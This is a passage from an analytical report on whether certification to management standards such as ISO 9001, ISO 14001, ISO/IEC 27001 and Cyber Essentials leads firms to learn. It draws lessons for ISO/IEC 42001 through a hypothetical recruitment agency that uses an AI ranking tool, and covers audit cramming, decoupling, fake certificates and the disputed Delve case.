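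The survey's data may also be unreliable. About 37% of the firms counted as certified, which seems high given that Lo and colleagues report only 56,251 OHSAS 18001 certificates worldwide in 2009, around the time of the survey. The sample deliberately included many large firms, which may explain part of this, but some managers may also have confused a certificate with an ordinary safety plan.

### Conflicting results on pollution

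Findings conflict more across studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) used the government's inventory of toxic waste to follow 7,899 American manufacturing sites. They judged each site's performance by whether it produced more or less waste than expected for its size and industry.

Sites were more likely to certify if their potential buyers were far away or abroad, or if they had long-term ties with their buyers. This suggests that firms use certificates to inform buyers who can't easily check for themselves. Certified sites were more likely to have a working environmental management system, so the certificates did contain some information.

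But a working management system does not necessarily reduce pollution. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 94 papers, lists the study by King and colleagues among those that found no significant improvement in environmental performance from the standard.

Potoski and Prakash (2005) reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied nearly 3,700 sites regulated under the US Clean Air Act and estimated that certified sites complied with the law better than they would have without certification. The result held after they accounted for each site's compliance history. In *Covenants with weak swords*, which covers over 3,000 such sites, they found that certified sites reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and penalties.

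The studies measured different things. A factory could break fewer rules and release less into the air while producing as much toxic waste as before. According to *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements*, most earlier research measured only one kind of pollution or only legal compliance, and so may have underestimated the overall benefit.

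The choice of comparison may also matter. For example, a factory with no environmental management system might cut its waste by 2%, while two others, one with an uncertified system and one with a certified system, each cut theirs by 10%. The certified factory did much better than the one with no system, but no better than the one with an uncertified system. A researcher comparing certified with uncertified factories could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on how many of the uncertified factories had a system.

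If the factories' results are typical, the reduction in waste comes from the system, not the certificate. A small firm could then get most of the practical benefit of ISO/IEC 42001 by following it without paying for an audit, or by using the NIST framework. However, some firms might not set up a system without the prospect of an audit.

#### What the review found

Boiral and colleagues counted how many papers found a positive effect on each outcome:

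| Outcome | Papers finding an improvement |
|---|---|
| Legal compliance | 14 of 14 |
| Energy and resource use | 12 of 13 |
| Image and relations with outsiders | 20 of 22 |
| Employees' training and knowledge | 5 of 6 |
| Waste | 16 of 19 |
| Environmental performance in general | 9 of 14 |
| Air pollution | 10 of 16 |
| Water pollution | 2 of 6 |

These counts weight weak and strong papers equally, and they probably overstate the improvement. Of the 94 papers, 81% relied on people's perceptions for evidence of environmental impact, and only 14% used databases of actual pollution. Among the papers that specified who answered the questions, about three-quarters had asked environmental managers or specialists, who are often responsible for making the standard work. Only 5% of the papers included the views of outsiders such as consultants or public officials.

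The results are least favourable for air and water pollution, which instruments can measure, and nearly unanimous for a company's image. Managers' generosity in judging their own work would explain this pattern, although water pollution may simply be harder to reduce. The managers' unanimous answer on compliance is more credible because Potoski and Prakash found the same in a large sample of regulated sites.

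### Small firms and learning

The evidence on firm size is mixed. In the review by Boiral and colleagues, most of the ten papers that considered size concluded that larger businesses do better because they have more resources, skills or incentives. Across the whole review, seven papers mentioned a lack of internal capability as an obstacle, and eighteen mentioned costs or a lack of resources. But the Californian companies with about 25 employees did well after adopting ISO 9001, though mainly on business results. Neither finding shows that a firm with nobody trained in the subject can teach itself from a standard's text. A small manufacturer that adopts a quality standard usually knows its own product well, while the recruitment agency knows recruitment but not ranking software.

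Eight papers looked at how long firms had held their certificates, and most found that the standard worked better for firms that had been certified longer. This could mean that firms learn by repeating the cycle of checks and corrections. It could also be another selection effect, if firms that benefit little from the standard give up their certificates and drop out of the comparison.

Direct measures of learning are rare. Five of six papers reported better training or knowledge among employees, but in this literature such reports usually come from managers. A better measure would be to ask employees, before and after adoption, to recognize a hazard or explain what they would do about one. None of the large outcome studies did this, and any learning they inferred was based on injuries, emissions or growth.

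King and colleagues came closest to observing organizations learn, although they used their measure for another purpose. American factories had to report production changes that could reduce waste, and where the idea for each change came from. King and colleagues treated a factory as having a working management system if ideas came from internal audits, team management or a formal employee suggestion scheme. This measures whether an organization uses its own checks to find out what to change.

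Something similar would work for AI. The recruitment agency put a second recruiter on duty on Mondays because its own internal audit found unopened CVs. A researcher could ask a hundred agencies to list every change they made to their use of AI in the past year and what prompted it. If nearly all the changes came from vendors' updates or a consultant's template, the standard probably taught the agencies little.

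### What carries over to AI

The benefits of ISO 9001's general routines seem likely to carry over to ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires a firm to assign responsibilities, check its work and correct mistakes. If those routines reduced injuries at American workplaces, they could plausibly reduce the number of applicants whom recruiters reject without reading their CVs. The selection effect probably carries over too, because careful firms usually find any certificate easier to get. The 20% estimate does not carry over, because it depends on the hazards, workforce and regulations of those workplaces.

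Workplace injuries are easier to study, and perhaps easier to prevent, than errors by a tool that ranks job applicants. An injured worker usually knows about the injury, and the employer often has to record it. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last may receive only a rejection and never suspect the tool. The agency doesn't know either, unless somebody reads the low-ranked CVs.

Better management could therefore make a firm's record look worse. Suppose an agency that has adopted the standard wrongly rejects 40 good applicants a year and its new checks find 10 of them, while a competitor without the standard wrongly rejects 60 and never checks. The first agency records 10 failures and the second records none. A researcher who compared their incident logs would conclude that the standard did harm. In Iran, the worry was that certified companies might record fewer injuries than occurred,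 which would make the standard look more effective than it was. With AI, incident records could easily make a standard look less effective than it is, at least in the first years after adoption.

The researcher could avoid relying on recruiters' logs by sending matched fictitious applications to certified and uncertified agencies, before and after certification, and counting how many led to an interview. The applications would test both the tool and the people using it. This method would work for hiring but not for every use of AI. It wouldn't detect, for example, a summary that leaves out an important sentence in a client's contract.

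The agency also has less control over the hazard than a factory does. A factory can put a guard on a machine, but the agency can't change how the ranking tool scores a career break. It can only pressure the vendor, switch to another product, or change what recruiters do with the rankings. A standard might therefore have a smaller effect on a deployer than on a provider, even if both followed it equally well.

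The speed at which AI products change is a problem for researchers as well as firms. Viswanathan and colleagues had more than twenty years of data, and the financial gains from ISO 9000 were clear under every comparison only after three years. In that time, a vendor may replace its ranking model several times. If every agency used the same product, an update would affect certified and uncertified agencies alike, and difference-in-differences would cancel it out. But careful agencies may choose different vendors from careless ones. If the careful agencies' vendor happened to fix its treatment of career breaks in the year they certified, the researcher would credit the standard with an improvement that came from a software update. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would need to know which product and version each agency used, and most small agencies don't keep a record of that unless something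 like ISO/IEC 42001 has prompted them to.

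## Why do some certified organizations learn little?

The 20% fall in injuries at certified American workplaces is an average, so almost nothing may have changed at many of them. Research on ISO 9000 and ISO 14001 explains fairly well how an organization can hold a certificate for years and learn little from it. None of this research concerns ISO/IEC 42001, but a firm seeking that certificate goes through the same kind of audit.

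### Studying for the audit

Olivier Boiral, a management researcher at Université Laval, interviewed 60 people in 60 ISO 9000-certified organizations in Quebec. In *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), he compared certification with the behaviour of students who want a degree more than an education.

Organizations left their preparation until shortly before the audit. Staff memorized answers to likely questions, and managers wrote documents for the auditor that nobody else would use. The audits lasted two or three days and were predictable. More than a third of the interviewees said without being asked that success depended on knowing the date in advance. The true share who held that view is probably higher, since others might have agreed if Boiral had asked them.

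No interviewee said that the audit had gone badly. All 60 organizations had a certificate, so any that failed and gave up would be missing from the sample. Still, an organization that keeps its certificate goes through an audit every year, so one would expect some interviewees to remember a bad audit.

The recruitment agency could pass in the same way. If its audit is in mid-June, the operations manager could hand out a page of model answers on 1 June and remind recruiters to open every CV. An auditor who watches a recruiter work during the audit will then see the rule followed. But if the auditor picks rejections from March, before anyone was thinking about the audit, the software's records will show the unopened CVs. Knowing the audit date helps a firm most with things that leave no record, such as whether a recruiter thought about a CV before agreeing with its ranking.

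Boiral's sixty interviews in one province can show how organizations cram for audits, but not how common cramming is among more than a million certificate holders. He usually interviewed only one person per organization, who may have been unusually cynical or loyal. He also found real learning in some organizations. Even cramming can teach something. A recruiter who opens every CV for two weeks may find a few good applicants near the bottom of the list and trust the ranking less.

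### Decoupling and the ritual of auditing

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the underlying mechanism, decoupling, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt policies, job titles and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and that this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps with the work. When the official procedures get in the way, organizations keep them on paper and work as before. This can happen without anyone lying. The agency's director may sincerely sign a rule that recruiters open every CV. A team leader may just as sincerely tell them to clear 200 applications by five o'clock, and the gap persists as long as nobody compares the two instructions.

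Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can make this worse. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check the organization's own system for controlling it. The organization responds by producing records that are easy to audit, which reassure outsiders without telling them much about the work. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". At the agency, a log of opened CVs is easier to audit than a recruiter's judgement, so the manager will be tempted to spend most of the time on the log. Power offered this as an interpretation and did not measure how many audits are empty. Records can also be informative, as the agency's log was when it revealed 11 unopened CVs. His argument is most persuasive where nobody measures results, which is the case for most uses of AI.

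Organizations also differ in what they do with the same standard. Boiral (2007) studied nine organizations certified to ISO 14001 and found that each adapted the standard to its own objectives and constraints. What managers said about the system didn't always match what people did. *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (Yin and Schmeidler, 2008) summarizes the four patterns Boiral identified. In "ritual" and "decoupled" integration, few people took part and nobody seriously questioned existing practices. In "mobilized" and "proactive" integration, employees and production managers applied the standard and changed how they worked.

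Boiral's earlier work on ISO 9000, which Yin and Schmeidler also summarize, suggests that whether an organization learns from a standard doesn't depend only on whether it adopted the standard for its own sake or to impress customers. He sorted people into "quality enthusiasts", dissenters and "ceremonial integrators", who changed as little as possible. All three groups agreed that outside legitimacy was a strong motive for adopting the standard. So the agency could seek a certificate purely to win the hospital group's contract and still learn from it, if somebody there takes the exercises seriously.

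### Customers who check

Outside pressure can also improve implementation if customers check more than the certificate. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, studied 172 suppliers in China that all held ISO 9000 certificates. The suppliers chose how fully to implement the standard based on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected for falling short.

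This makes decoupling look more like a calculation than a defect in some firms' culture. The agency gains nothing commercially by reading CVs in March if the hospital group files its certificate and never asks another question. But if the hospital group visits once a year, picks ten rejected nurses and asks a recruiter to explain each decision, the agency has a reason to follow the rule all year. The visit has to carry consequences, because an agency that expects to keep the contract whatever the hospital finds can treat the visit as another audit to prepare for at the last minute.

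Part of this pattern could be a selection effect, because demanding customers may choose suppliers that were already careful.

The finding may also apply less well to AI. A buyer of machine parts can measure them, so it can often tell when a supplier's quality system exists only on paper. The hospital group sees the nurses the agency puts forward, but not those the ranking tool ranked low. The group's purchasing manager may know no more about AI than the agency does. Rejected applicants have the strongest reason to monitor the agency, but they aren't its customers and can't threaten to cancel a contract.

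### The same certificate with different results

If certified organizations differ this much, their results should differ too. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) tested this with ISO 14001 and compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities.

| Comparison with uncertified facilities | Environmental performance |
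|---|---|
| All certified facilities | No significant difference |
| Certified, low-quality implementation | No significant difference |
| Certified, high-quality implementation | Better |

Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes low-quality implementers as facilities that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems. Customers therefore couldn't conclude from a certificate alone that a facility performed better than an uncertified one. The certificate could have been useful to customers who also knew how well the facility had implemented the standard.

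Some of the difference between good and bad implementers could be another selection effect, this time among certificate holders. A factory with a capable environmental manager might have polluted less even without the standard.

Yin and Schmeidler sent a survey to 3,196 American holders of ISO 14001 certificates in 2005 and 2006, asking how far each facility had integrated the standard into its daily operations. About 40% reported doing so to a large or very large extent. About 32% reported a medium extent or less, including almost 11% that had made little or no effort. Only 13% replied, and most respondents were environmental managers, who tend to think well of the standard, so the true share of facilities that made little effort is probably higher.

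Facilities with more integration reported more environmental improvement, but the correlation was only 0.30. On its own, integration would account for about 9% of the variation in reported improvement (0.30² = 0.09). The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.37, for facilities that had added performance management, which meant setting clear goals, measuring progress and checking whether they were meeting them. ISO 14001 lets each organization decide how far to do this. Both relationships held after Yin and Schmeidler allowed for industry, size and years since certification. However, the same people rated both the effort and the improvement, so an enthusiastic manager could have given both high scores.

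For the recruitment agency, performance management would mean setting a target for the number of wrongly rejected applicants. A firm without AI expertise is likely to leave this out, because an auditor may accept a simple check that recruiters open CVs.

### Certificates and documents for sale

An organization can also buy a certificate without doing the work. *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) draws on interviews with 40 senior quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. It distinguishes four kinds of fake certificate, and a customer would need different checks to detect them.

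| Kind | What the organization has | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | A copy of a real certificate with the name changed | Asking the certification body |
| Unaccredited | A certificate from a body that no recognized accreditor oversees | Checking the accreditation |
| Paperwork only | A real certificate based on a copied, generic manual | Reading the manual |
| Implemented but unused | A tailored system that a consultant built, with invented records | Talking to staff and watching them work |

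The right-hand column partly goes beyond what Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral recommend, but it follows from their descriptions. A database of certificates can expose only the first two kinds, because an accredited body did issue the certificates in the last two.

About 70% of the interviewees thought outright counterfeit certificates were not the majority, because genuine ones were so easy to get. One had been offered a certificate for about €6,000. Around 70% also said auditors might carry out follow-up audits without visiting the company. One interviewee, who audited factories with ready-made quality systems, found that people there knew very little about ISO 9001 or their own documents.

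Fast certification can be a warning sign. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral put the usual time to implement ISO 9001 and get certified at 12 to 18 months, but most interviewees said it took about three months or less in China. A 2015 report by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) advised certification bodies to look closely at firms that claimed to have implemented the standard in three months or less. By that test, the 90 days that SureCloud suggests for ISO/IEC 42001 would also deserve a close look, although a firm that already has an information-security system has a legitimate reason to be quick.

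Nobody knows how common fake certificates are. One interviewee, who audited suppliers for American clients, estimated that half were fake, and another put it at three-quarters. But in UNIDO's survey of nearly 7,000 company representatives, 75% rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral suspect that the companies gave the answers expected of them, particularly since China's accreditation body promoted the report. Their own sample is biased the other way, because they found interviewees partly through other interviewees, and people who check suppliers for a living see a lot of bad ones. Interviewees also described similar practices in Europe and North America, and the American accreditation body ANAB has listed fake certificates from countries including Spain, Italy, Sweden and the United States.

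#### The dispute over Delve

Firms can now use software to produce the documents faster. Delve, an American startup, sells a platform that helps firms prepare for ISO/IEC 27001 and for SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls. In January 2026, one of its founders told Inc. that Delve had over 1,000 customers, the magazine reports in *The Delve Scandal*.

Two months later, an anonymous writer who said they had worked for a client accused the company of fraud. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the platform let customers click to accept prewritten policies, ten default risks, three ready-made security incidents for a practice exercise, and minutes of board meetings that had never happened. The writer's own company knew its policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions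 and that audit firms approved them without real checks.

Delve denies the accusations. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve then offered all its customers free re-audits from April 2026, Infinity Compliance reports. Neither the anonymous accusations nor this offer proves that Delve did what it is accused of.

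Whether the evidence was fake matters a great deal to anyone who relied on the reports, but less for what customers learned. Even if every document was an honest template, a customer that accepts ten default risks has not looked for its own. The recruitment agency could accept a list of ten sensible risks about passwords, backups and biased algorithms without discovering that its recruiters stop reading halfway down the ranking.

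DeepDelver also recounts that the sales team promised compliance in about ten hours of work, and that the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with ISO/IEC 27001 included. On those terms, a certificate would cost a careless firm no more than a careful one. Many security managers seem to dislike fast programmes, judging by the survey that Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk*. But an opinion survey can't show whether firms that certified quickly had more security failures.

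The Delve case concerns information security, and no comparable case seems to have come to light for ISO/IEC 42001, but the same kind of software already covers that standard. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a profile of another American compliance company, describes a platform that supports more than 30 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, and lets customers reuse evidence from one certification in the next. This makes sense for staff lists and document control, since nobody learns anything by entering them twice, but less sense for an impact assessment, because an information-security file contains nothing about applicants with career breaks.

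#### Documents that a chatbot writes

A firm no longer needs a special platform for this. The operations manager could give a general-purpose chatbot the agency's website and the vendor's brochure, and have an AI policy, a risk register and a statement of applicability within a morning. These documents would probably be better than the manager's own drafts, and they would most likely mention career breaks.

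Chatbot-written manuals make an auditor's job harder. An auditor can spot a copied manual because it doesn't mention the company's actual work, but a chatbot can write one full of plausible detail about Monday backlogs and nursing vacancies. Good documents are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that anyone understands them. An auditor would have to rely more on records that the software keeps automatically and on conversations with recruiters. Asking what the agency changed in the chatbot's draft, and why, would also help.

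The same chatbot could also supply the feedback that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The manager could write a risk entry first, ask the chatbot what is wrong with it, and then read twenty low-ranked CVs to check the criticism. DeepDelver got a little of this kind of feedback from Delve's chat assistant, which reportedly advised more than half the time that the evidence on the platform was insufficient. There seems to be no study comparing firms whose managers use AI to write their documents with firms whose managers use it to criticize them, so we can only guess which habit will become more common. Having AI write the documents is quicker, which gives managers facing an audit deadline a reason to prefer it.

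### Why the average effect can still be positive

The evidence on decoupling doesn't contradict the finding that certified workplaces had fewer injuries. An average of 20% can come from a mixture of workplaces that changed a lot and workplaces that changed nothing. If all the workplaces had similar numbers of injuries to begin with and certification made none of them worse, the arithmetic would be:

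| Share of certified workplaces where nothing changed | Average reduction needed at the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One third | 30% |
| Half | 40% |
| Four fifths | 100% |

The last row is the upper limit, because if more than four-fifths of the certificates had been empty, the remaining workplaces would have had to prevent more injuries than would otherwise have happened. Even the reduction in the third row would be a lot for a management system to achieve. So if the 20% estimate is about right, it can't be true that nearly all safety certificates are for show, though a third of them could easily be.

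Differences in how well facilities implement a standard also help to explain why studies of the same standard disagree. If half of the certified facilities change nothing, the average effect is half as large, and a researcher needs roughly four times as many facilities to detect it. Aravind and Christmann found no significant difference in their overall comparison. Certification may have had no average effect, or the low-quality implementers may have made the average effect too small to detect in that sample.

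The studies also differed in the certificates they covered. The injury study used records from some of the world's largest certification bodies, which wouldn't include workplaces with forged certificates or certificates from unaccredited bodies. The interviewees in China trusted the large international bodies more than the rest. The 20% figure may therefore reflect only the better certifiers, and a small firm that buys the cheapest certificate it can find shouldn't expect the same result.

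Another reason to expect more empty certificates in AI than in workplace safety is that injuries cost an employer money through absence, compensation and higher insurance premiums. A factory manager therefore has a reason to make the safety system work even if no customer ever checks it. The agency usually loses no money when the ranking tool ranks a good nurse too low, because it fills the vacancy with someone else and collects the same fee.

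## What has information security learned from checklists and certificates?

ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, lets each firm choose its own controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A firm that writes its own rules can write ones that are easy to keep. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014, instead names five technical controls that every organization should have.

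Cyber Essentials requires the recruitment agency to install security updates within 14 days. ISO/IEC 27001 instead requires the operations manager to judge how dangerous a late update would be, set a deadline and defend it to an auditor. A manager who knows nothing about computer attacks can follow the 14-day rule, but might set a three-month deadline if left to decide.

| | Cyber Essentials | ISO/IEC 27001 |
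|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the controls | The scheme's designers | The firm |
| What the firm has to judge | Whether it meets each requirement | Which risks matter and what to do about them |
| What it covers | Common attacks from the internet | Any risk to the firm's information |
| How long a certificate lasts | One year | Three years |

### Five controls for any firm

The list came from investigations of real attacks. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, recounts that government investigators studied attacks on several large organizations. (She heads industry assurance at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, or NCSC.) The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them:

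- firewalls, which filter traffic between the firm's network and the internet
- secure configuration, which means setting up computers so that they offer attackers few ways in
- user access control, which limits what each person's account can reach
- malware protection
- security update management

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains how the list stayed so short. The designers assumed an attacker who comes in from the internet with publicly known tools. When other experts suggested many more controls, the designers asked whether each would make a tangible difference against that attacker, knowing that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive. As a result, Cyber Essentials doesn't address more advanced attacks aimed at a particular firm.

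A firm can get Cyber Essentials certification at two levels. At the basic level, the firm fills in an online questionnaire, a director signs it off, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both levels require the same controls, so Plus adds only assurance that they are in place. If a manager wrongly believes that every laptop updates itself, the questionnaire will contain that mistake, but a test might find a laptop that doesn't.

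Large firms are far more likely than small ones to get certified. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), a vendor's analysis of government data, counts 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026.

| Business size | Certificates as a share of businesses | Share of certificates that went on to Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (up to 9 employees) | 1.4% | 28% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 7.4% | 30% |
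| Medium (50 to 249) | 24% | 40% |
| Large (250 or more) | 52% | 50% |

One organization can hold several certificates, so the true rates are probably a little lower. Uptake is rising in every group, and organizations renewed about 85% of the certificates due to expire in the latest quarter.

Many more firms report having the controls than hold the certificate. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 5% of businesses had a certificate, while around a quarter reported controls in all five areas without one, according to CyberSmart's *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review* (2026). But nobody checked the firms' answers, and a manager whose staff all share one password might report that the firm controls access.

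### What certified organizations say they learned

The fullest evidence on learning is Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned. In late 2023 the evaluators surveyed 606 organizations that held or had once held a certificate and 516 that never had. They also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders. They chose not to measure successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organizations may be reluctant to disclose them. The results therefore depend almost entirely on what organizations said about themselves.

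About 85% of certificate holders said the scheme had improved their understanding of cyber risks, although this includes 20% who said it had done so only to a limited extent. About three-quarters had taken steps beyond the five controls, most commonly adopting ISO/IEC 27001. Some firms may therefore learn first from the short list of controls and later from the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give beginners this kind of sequence.

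The comparison with uncertified organizations is less impressive:

| | Certified now or in the past | Never certified |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the risks, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| The same, micro organizations only | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Concern about a successful attack, out of 10 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Confident of protection against a common attack | 97% | 92% |
| Agree that the whole organization takes security seriously | 96% | 94% |

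Pye Tait Consulting attributes the high scores in the right-hand column partly to overconfidence. That is plausible, since people who have never looked for weaknesses in their systems may assume there are none. But it means a high score counts as understanding in one group and overconfidence in the other, so almost any result would have favoured the scheme. A ten-question test of what each respondent knew would have been more informative.

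Worried organizations may also have been more likely to get certified in the first place, which would explain the gap in concern without any learning. Certificate holders thought they would probably have put the controls in place anyway, and rated the extent to which they would have done so at between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for each control. Neither sample is a reliable cross-section, because certification bodies forwarded the survey to their own customers and only 6% of the uncertified organizations that interviewers phoned took part.

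The interviews are better evidence of learning because people described particular discoveries. About half of the interviewees said certification had exposed weaknesses. One small business had never thought about open ports, which let outside traffic into a network. A large one discovered 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their life. At a micro business, a mechanical engineer had set up the security and "thought I was doing quite well" until a local IT specialist found weaknesses in it.

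The engineer also learned from the specialist who found the holes, not only from the list. Ten of the 33 interviewees said their certification body regularly gave them useful advice. For AI, however, ISO/IEC 42006 forbids auditors from recommending specific solutions to clients. Cyber Essentials customers seem to get more help from their assessors. This helps them learn, but it could make an assessor reluctant to fail a firm that followed the advice.

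Some organizations had little interest in learning. When asked for their main reason for certifying, 35% named a contract that required it, 17% a customer's requirement, and only 16% a wish to improve their security. Two interviewees described the self-assessment as a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* said that many certified organizations still handle updates and administrator accounts informally. Organizations can evidently certify against fixed controls, too, without following them in daily work, although a missed 14-day deadline is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

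### Do the five controls work?

In 2015 Such and colleagues at Lancaster University analysed whether the controls would mitigate 200 vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. According to Pye Tait Consulting's summary of the results, the controls mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the controls. In a 2019 follow-up, the researchers identified 137 relevant vulnerabilities across 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these, partly mitigated 29%, and did not mitigate 1.5%.

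The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that a list of controls seems more effective when tested against a general collection of weaknesses than against those of actual small firms. Neither figure is the share of attacks that would fail, because an attacker may need only one weakness and many attacks begin by deceiving a person. Phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages, affected 38% of British businesses in the latest survey, according to CyberSmart. The five controls can limit the damage if a recruiter opens an infected attachment, but they can't stop the recruiter from paying a fake invoice.

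#### The 92% figure

British officials often cite a different figure, which appears on NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* page: organizations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Feryal Clark, the cybersecurity minister, used it in the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* to argue that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

Anne W explains that the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies a certificate. A month before the minister's speech, it appeared in *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) by IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government. Neither IASME's announcement nor Anne W's article gives the number of policies or claims. An earlier version of the figure, which Pye Tait Consulting quotes from the NCSC's 2023 annual review, was 80%. It used claims from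 2022 and compared certified organizations with others that held the same insurance policy. A rise from 80% to 92% means that certified firms' claims fell by more than half relative to everyone else's. That could happen if there were few claims at the start, or if the insurer changed its method.

Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how many claims the scheme prevented, because careful firms may be more likely to certify. Suppose that uncertified firms make 100 claims per 10,000 policies and certified firms make 8, which gives the 92% figure. If the certified firms would have made 20 claims without the scheme, it prevented 12 of them, a reduction of 60%, but if they would have made only 8 anyway, it prevented none.

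Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the firms that certify would have to be more than twelve times less likely to claim before they changed anything. But other differences may contribute. Firms may be more likely to forget insurance that came with a certificate than cover they bought themselves. The free policy is also small, with a limit of £25,000 according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* page. It covers only organizations that certify as a whole and have an annual turnover below £20 million, according to ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified*, so the claims figure offers little information about larger businesses.

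A result from St James's Place, a wealth-management company, is less vulnerable to this problem. The company required the more than 2,800 independent firms in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported around 80% fewer security incidents. Selection can't easily explain the fall, because the requirement applied to careless firms as well as careful ones. But the company gave no comparison with similar firms outside its network, and may have improved its security in other ways at the same time.

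### ISO/IEC 27001 and the evidence from certified companies

A management system doesn't guarantee that a firm has basic security controls in place. Pye Tait Consulting's survey included about 53 organizations that held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but had never obtained Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and a firm may have had a sound reason for leaving a control out. Still, a customer who assumed that a firm with the more demanding certificate also met the simpler requirements would often have been wrong.

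On the other hand, ISO/IEC 27001 can cover things that a list of five technical controls leaves out, such as what staff know and how a supplier handles data. An agency that stores passport scans with an outside company might need a rule about that company more than a better firewall, but it would discover this only by thinking about its own work.

*Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 125 certified companies in Germany about why they had adopted ISO/IEC 27001, what effects they had experienced and what obstacles they had faced. Earlier surveys of this kind had included at most 25 certified organizations. But all 125 companies were certified, so a manager's belief that security had improved couldn't be compared with what happened at similar companies without a certificate.

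In the earlier surveys that Mirtsch and colleagues review, firms adopted the standard mainly to reduce the risk of a breach, but also to improve their image, enter markets or increase sales. They struggled with cost, time, staffing and a lack of support from senior managers. In a survey of 152 uncertified organizations in Cyprus, the main reason for not adopting the standard was that its benefits couldn't be measured in money. Certification has also remained concentrated in the information-technology sector. If ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern, the vendor of the ranking tool will be certified long before the recruitment agency is.

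#### Share prices

Several researchers have used event studies to test whether investors value the certificate. An event study compares how a company's shares moved around a piece of news with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. The results are mixed. Tejay and Shoraka found no significant reaction among 32 American companies, and Hsu and colleagues found no financial benefit at 25 certified companies in Europe and the United States. Deane and colleagues studied 111 American announcements and found that shares rose by an average of 0.72% more than expected over two days.

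Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, found that share prices reacted negatively to 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications and positively to 145 Cyber Essentials certificates. The two groups of companies differed, so this doesn't show that the shorter list is better. The Cyber Essentials companies were among the 350 largest on the London market, and their certificates made them eligible for many UK government contracts, while the ISO/IEC 27001 companies came from more than twenty countries. Investors may also have expected ISO/IEC 27001 to lead to further spending, or suspected that a company had certified because of a breach it hadn't disclosed.

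Share prices are a poor measure of security because investors usually know less than the company does about how well its defences work. None of these results apply to a 30-person firm with no listed shares.

#### Breaches

None of these studies shows that ISO/IEC 27001 certification reduces companies' breaches. A 2022 study of Norwegian electricity-grid operators came closer by looking at technical security itself, and it found mixed effects from certification, according to *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues. Gandal and colleagues also write that there had been "virtually no econometric evidence" for the more basic claim that firms' spending on security makes attacks less likely.

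Timing is part of the difficulty, because a firm that has just suffered an attack often buys better security, so a survey taken afterwards will find that well-protected firms had more attacks. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which has now run for five years, was designed partly to avoid this problem by linking organizations' practices to what happens to them later.

### The Israeli study of security controls

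Gandal and colleagues encountered the timing problem in a government survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. The law required firms to respond, and 81% did. The survey asked about 20 security controls and any attacks the firm had to handle in the past 12 months. In a simple comparison that allowed for size, industry and internet use, firms with six basic controls were almost 10 percentage points more likely to report an incident, which made security look harmful. The six were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports.

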